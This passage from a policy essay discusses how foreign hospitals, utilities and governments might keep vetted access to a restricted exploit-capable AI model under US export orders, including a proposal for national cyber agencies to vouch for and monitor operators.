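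The European Commission spent months negotiating access for ENISA. Japan launched a financial task force on AI security in April, according to a Reuters report cited in the House letter. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian policy newsletter, Reddy treats American control of the models as a question of other countries' AI sovereignty and notes that Washington had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the order. The British defence think tank RUSI warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about access were quietly moving out of open politics.

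Anthropic's concerns about local laws and about someone diverting the model to another use are sensible for a tool that can build exploits. But they can be hard for a foreign hospital to address, since it has no control over its country's laws. A national cyber agency could vouch for its country's hospitals and utilities and take responsibility for monitoring them, which would give the developer better evidence than a single operator can provide.

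Foreign operators would still need protection from a sudden American order. A government worried about a bypass in a public model could suspend that model while letting vetted defenders keep the restricted one. The Commerce Department allowed this for selected American organisations on 26 June, two weeks after its ban on foreign nationals led Anthropic to cut off everyone. If it agreed in advance to exempt vetted defenders in allied countries, a hospital in Belgium would not lose access mid-repair because of a flaw in another product's safeguards.
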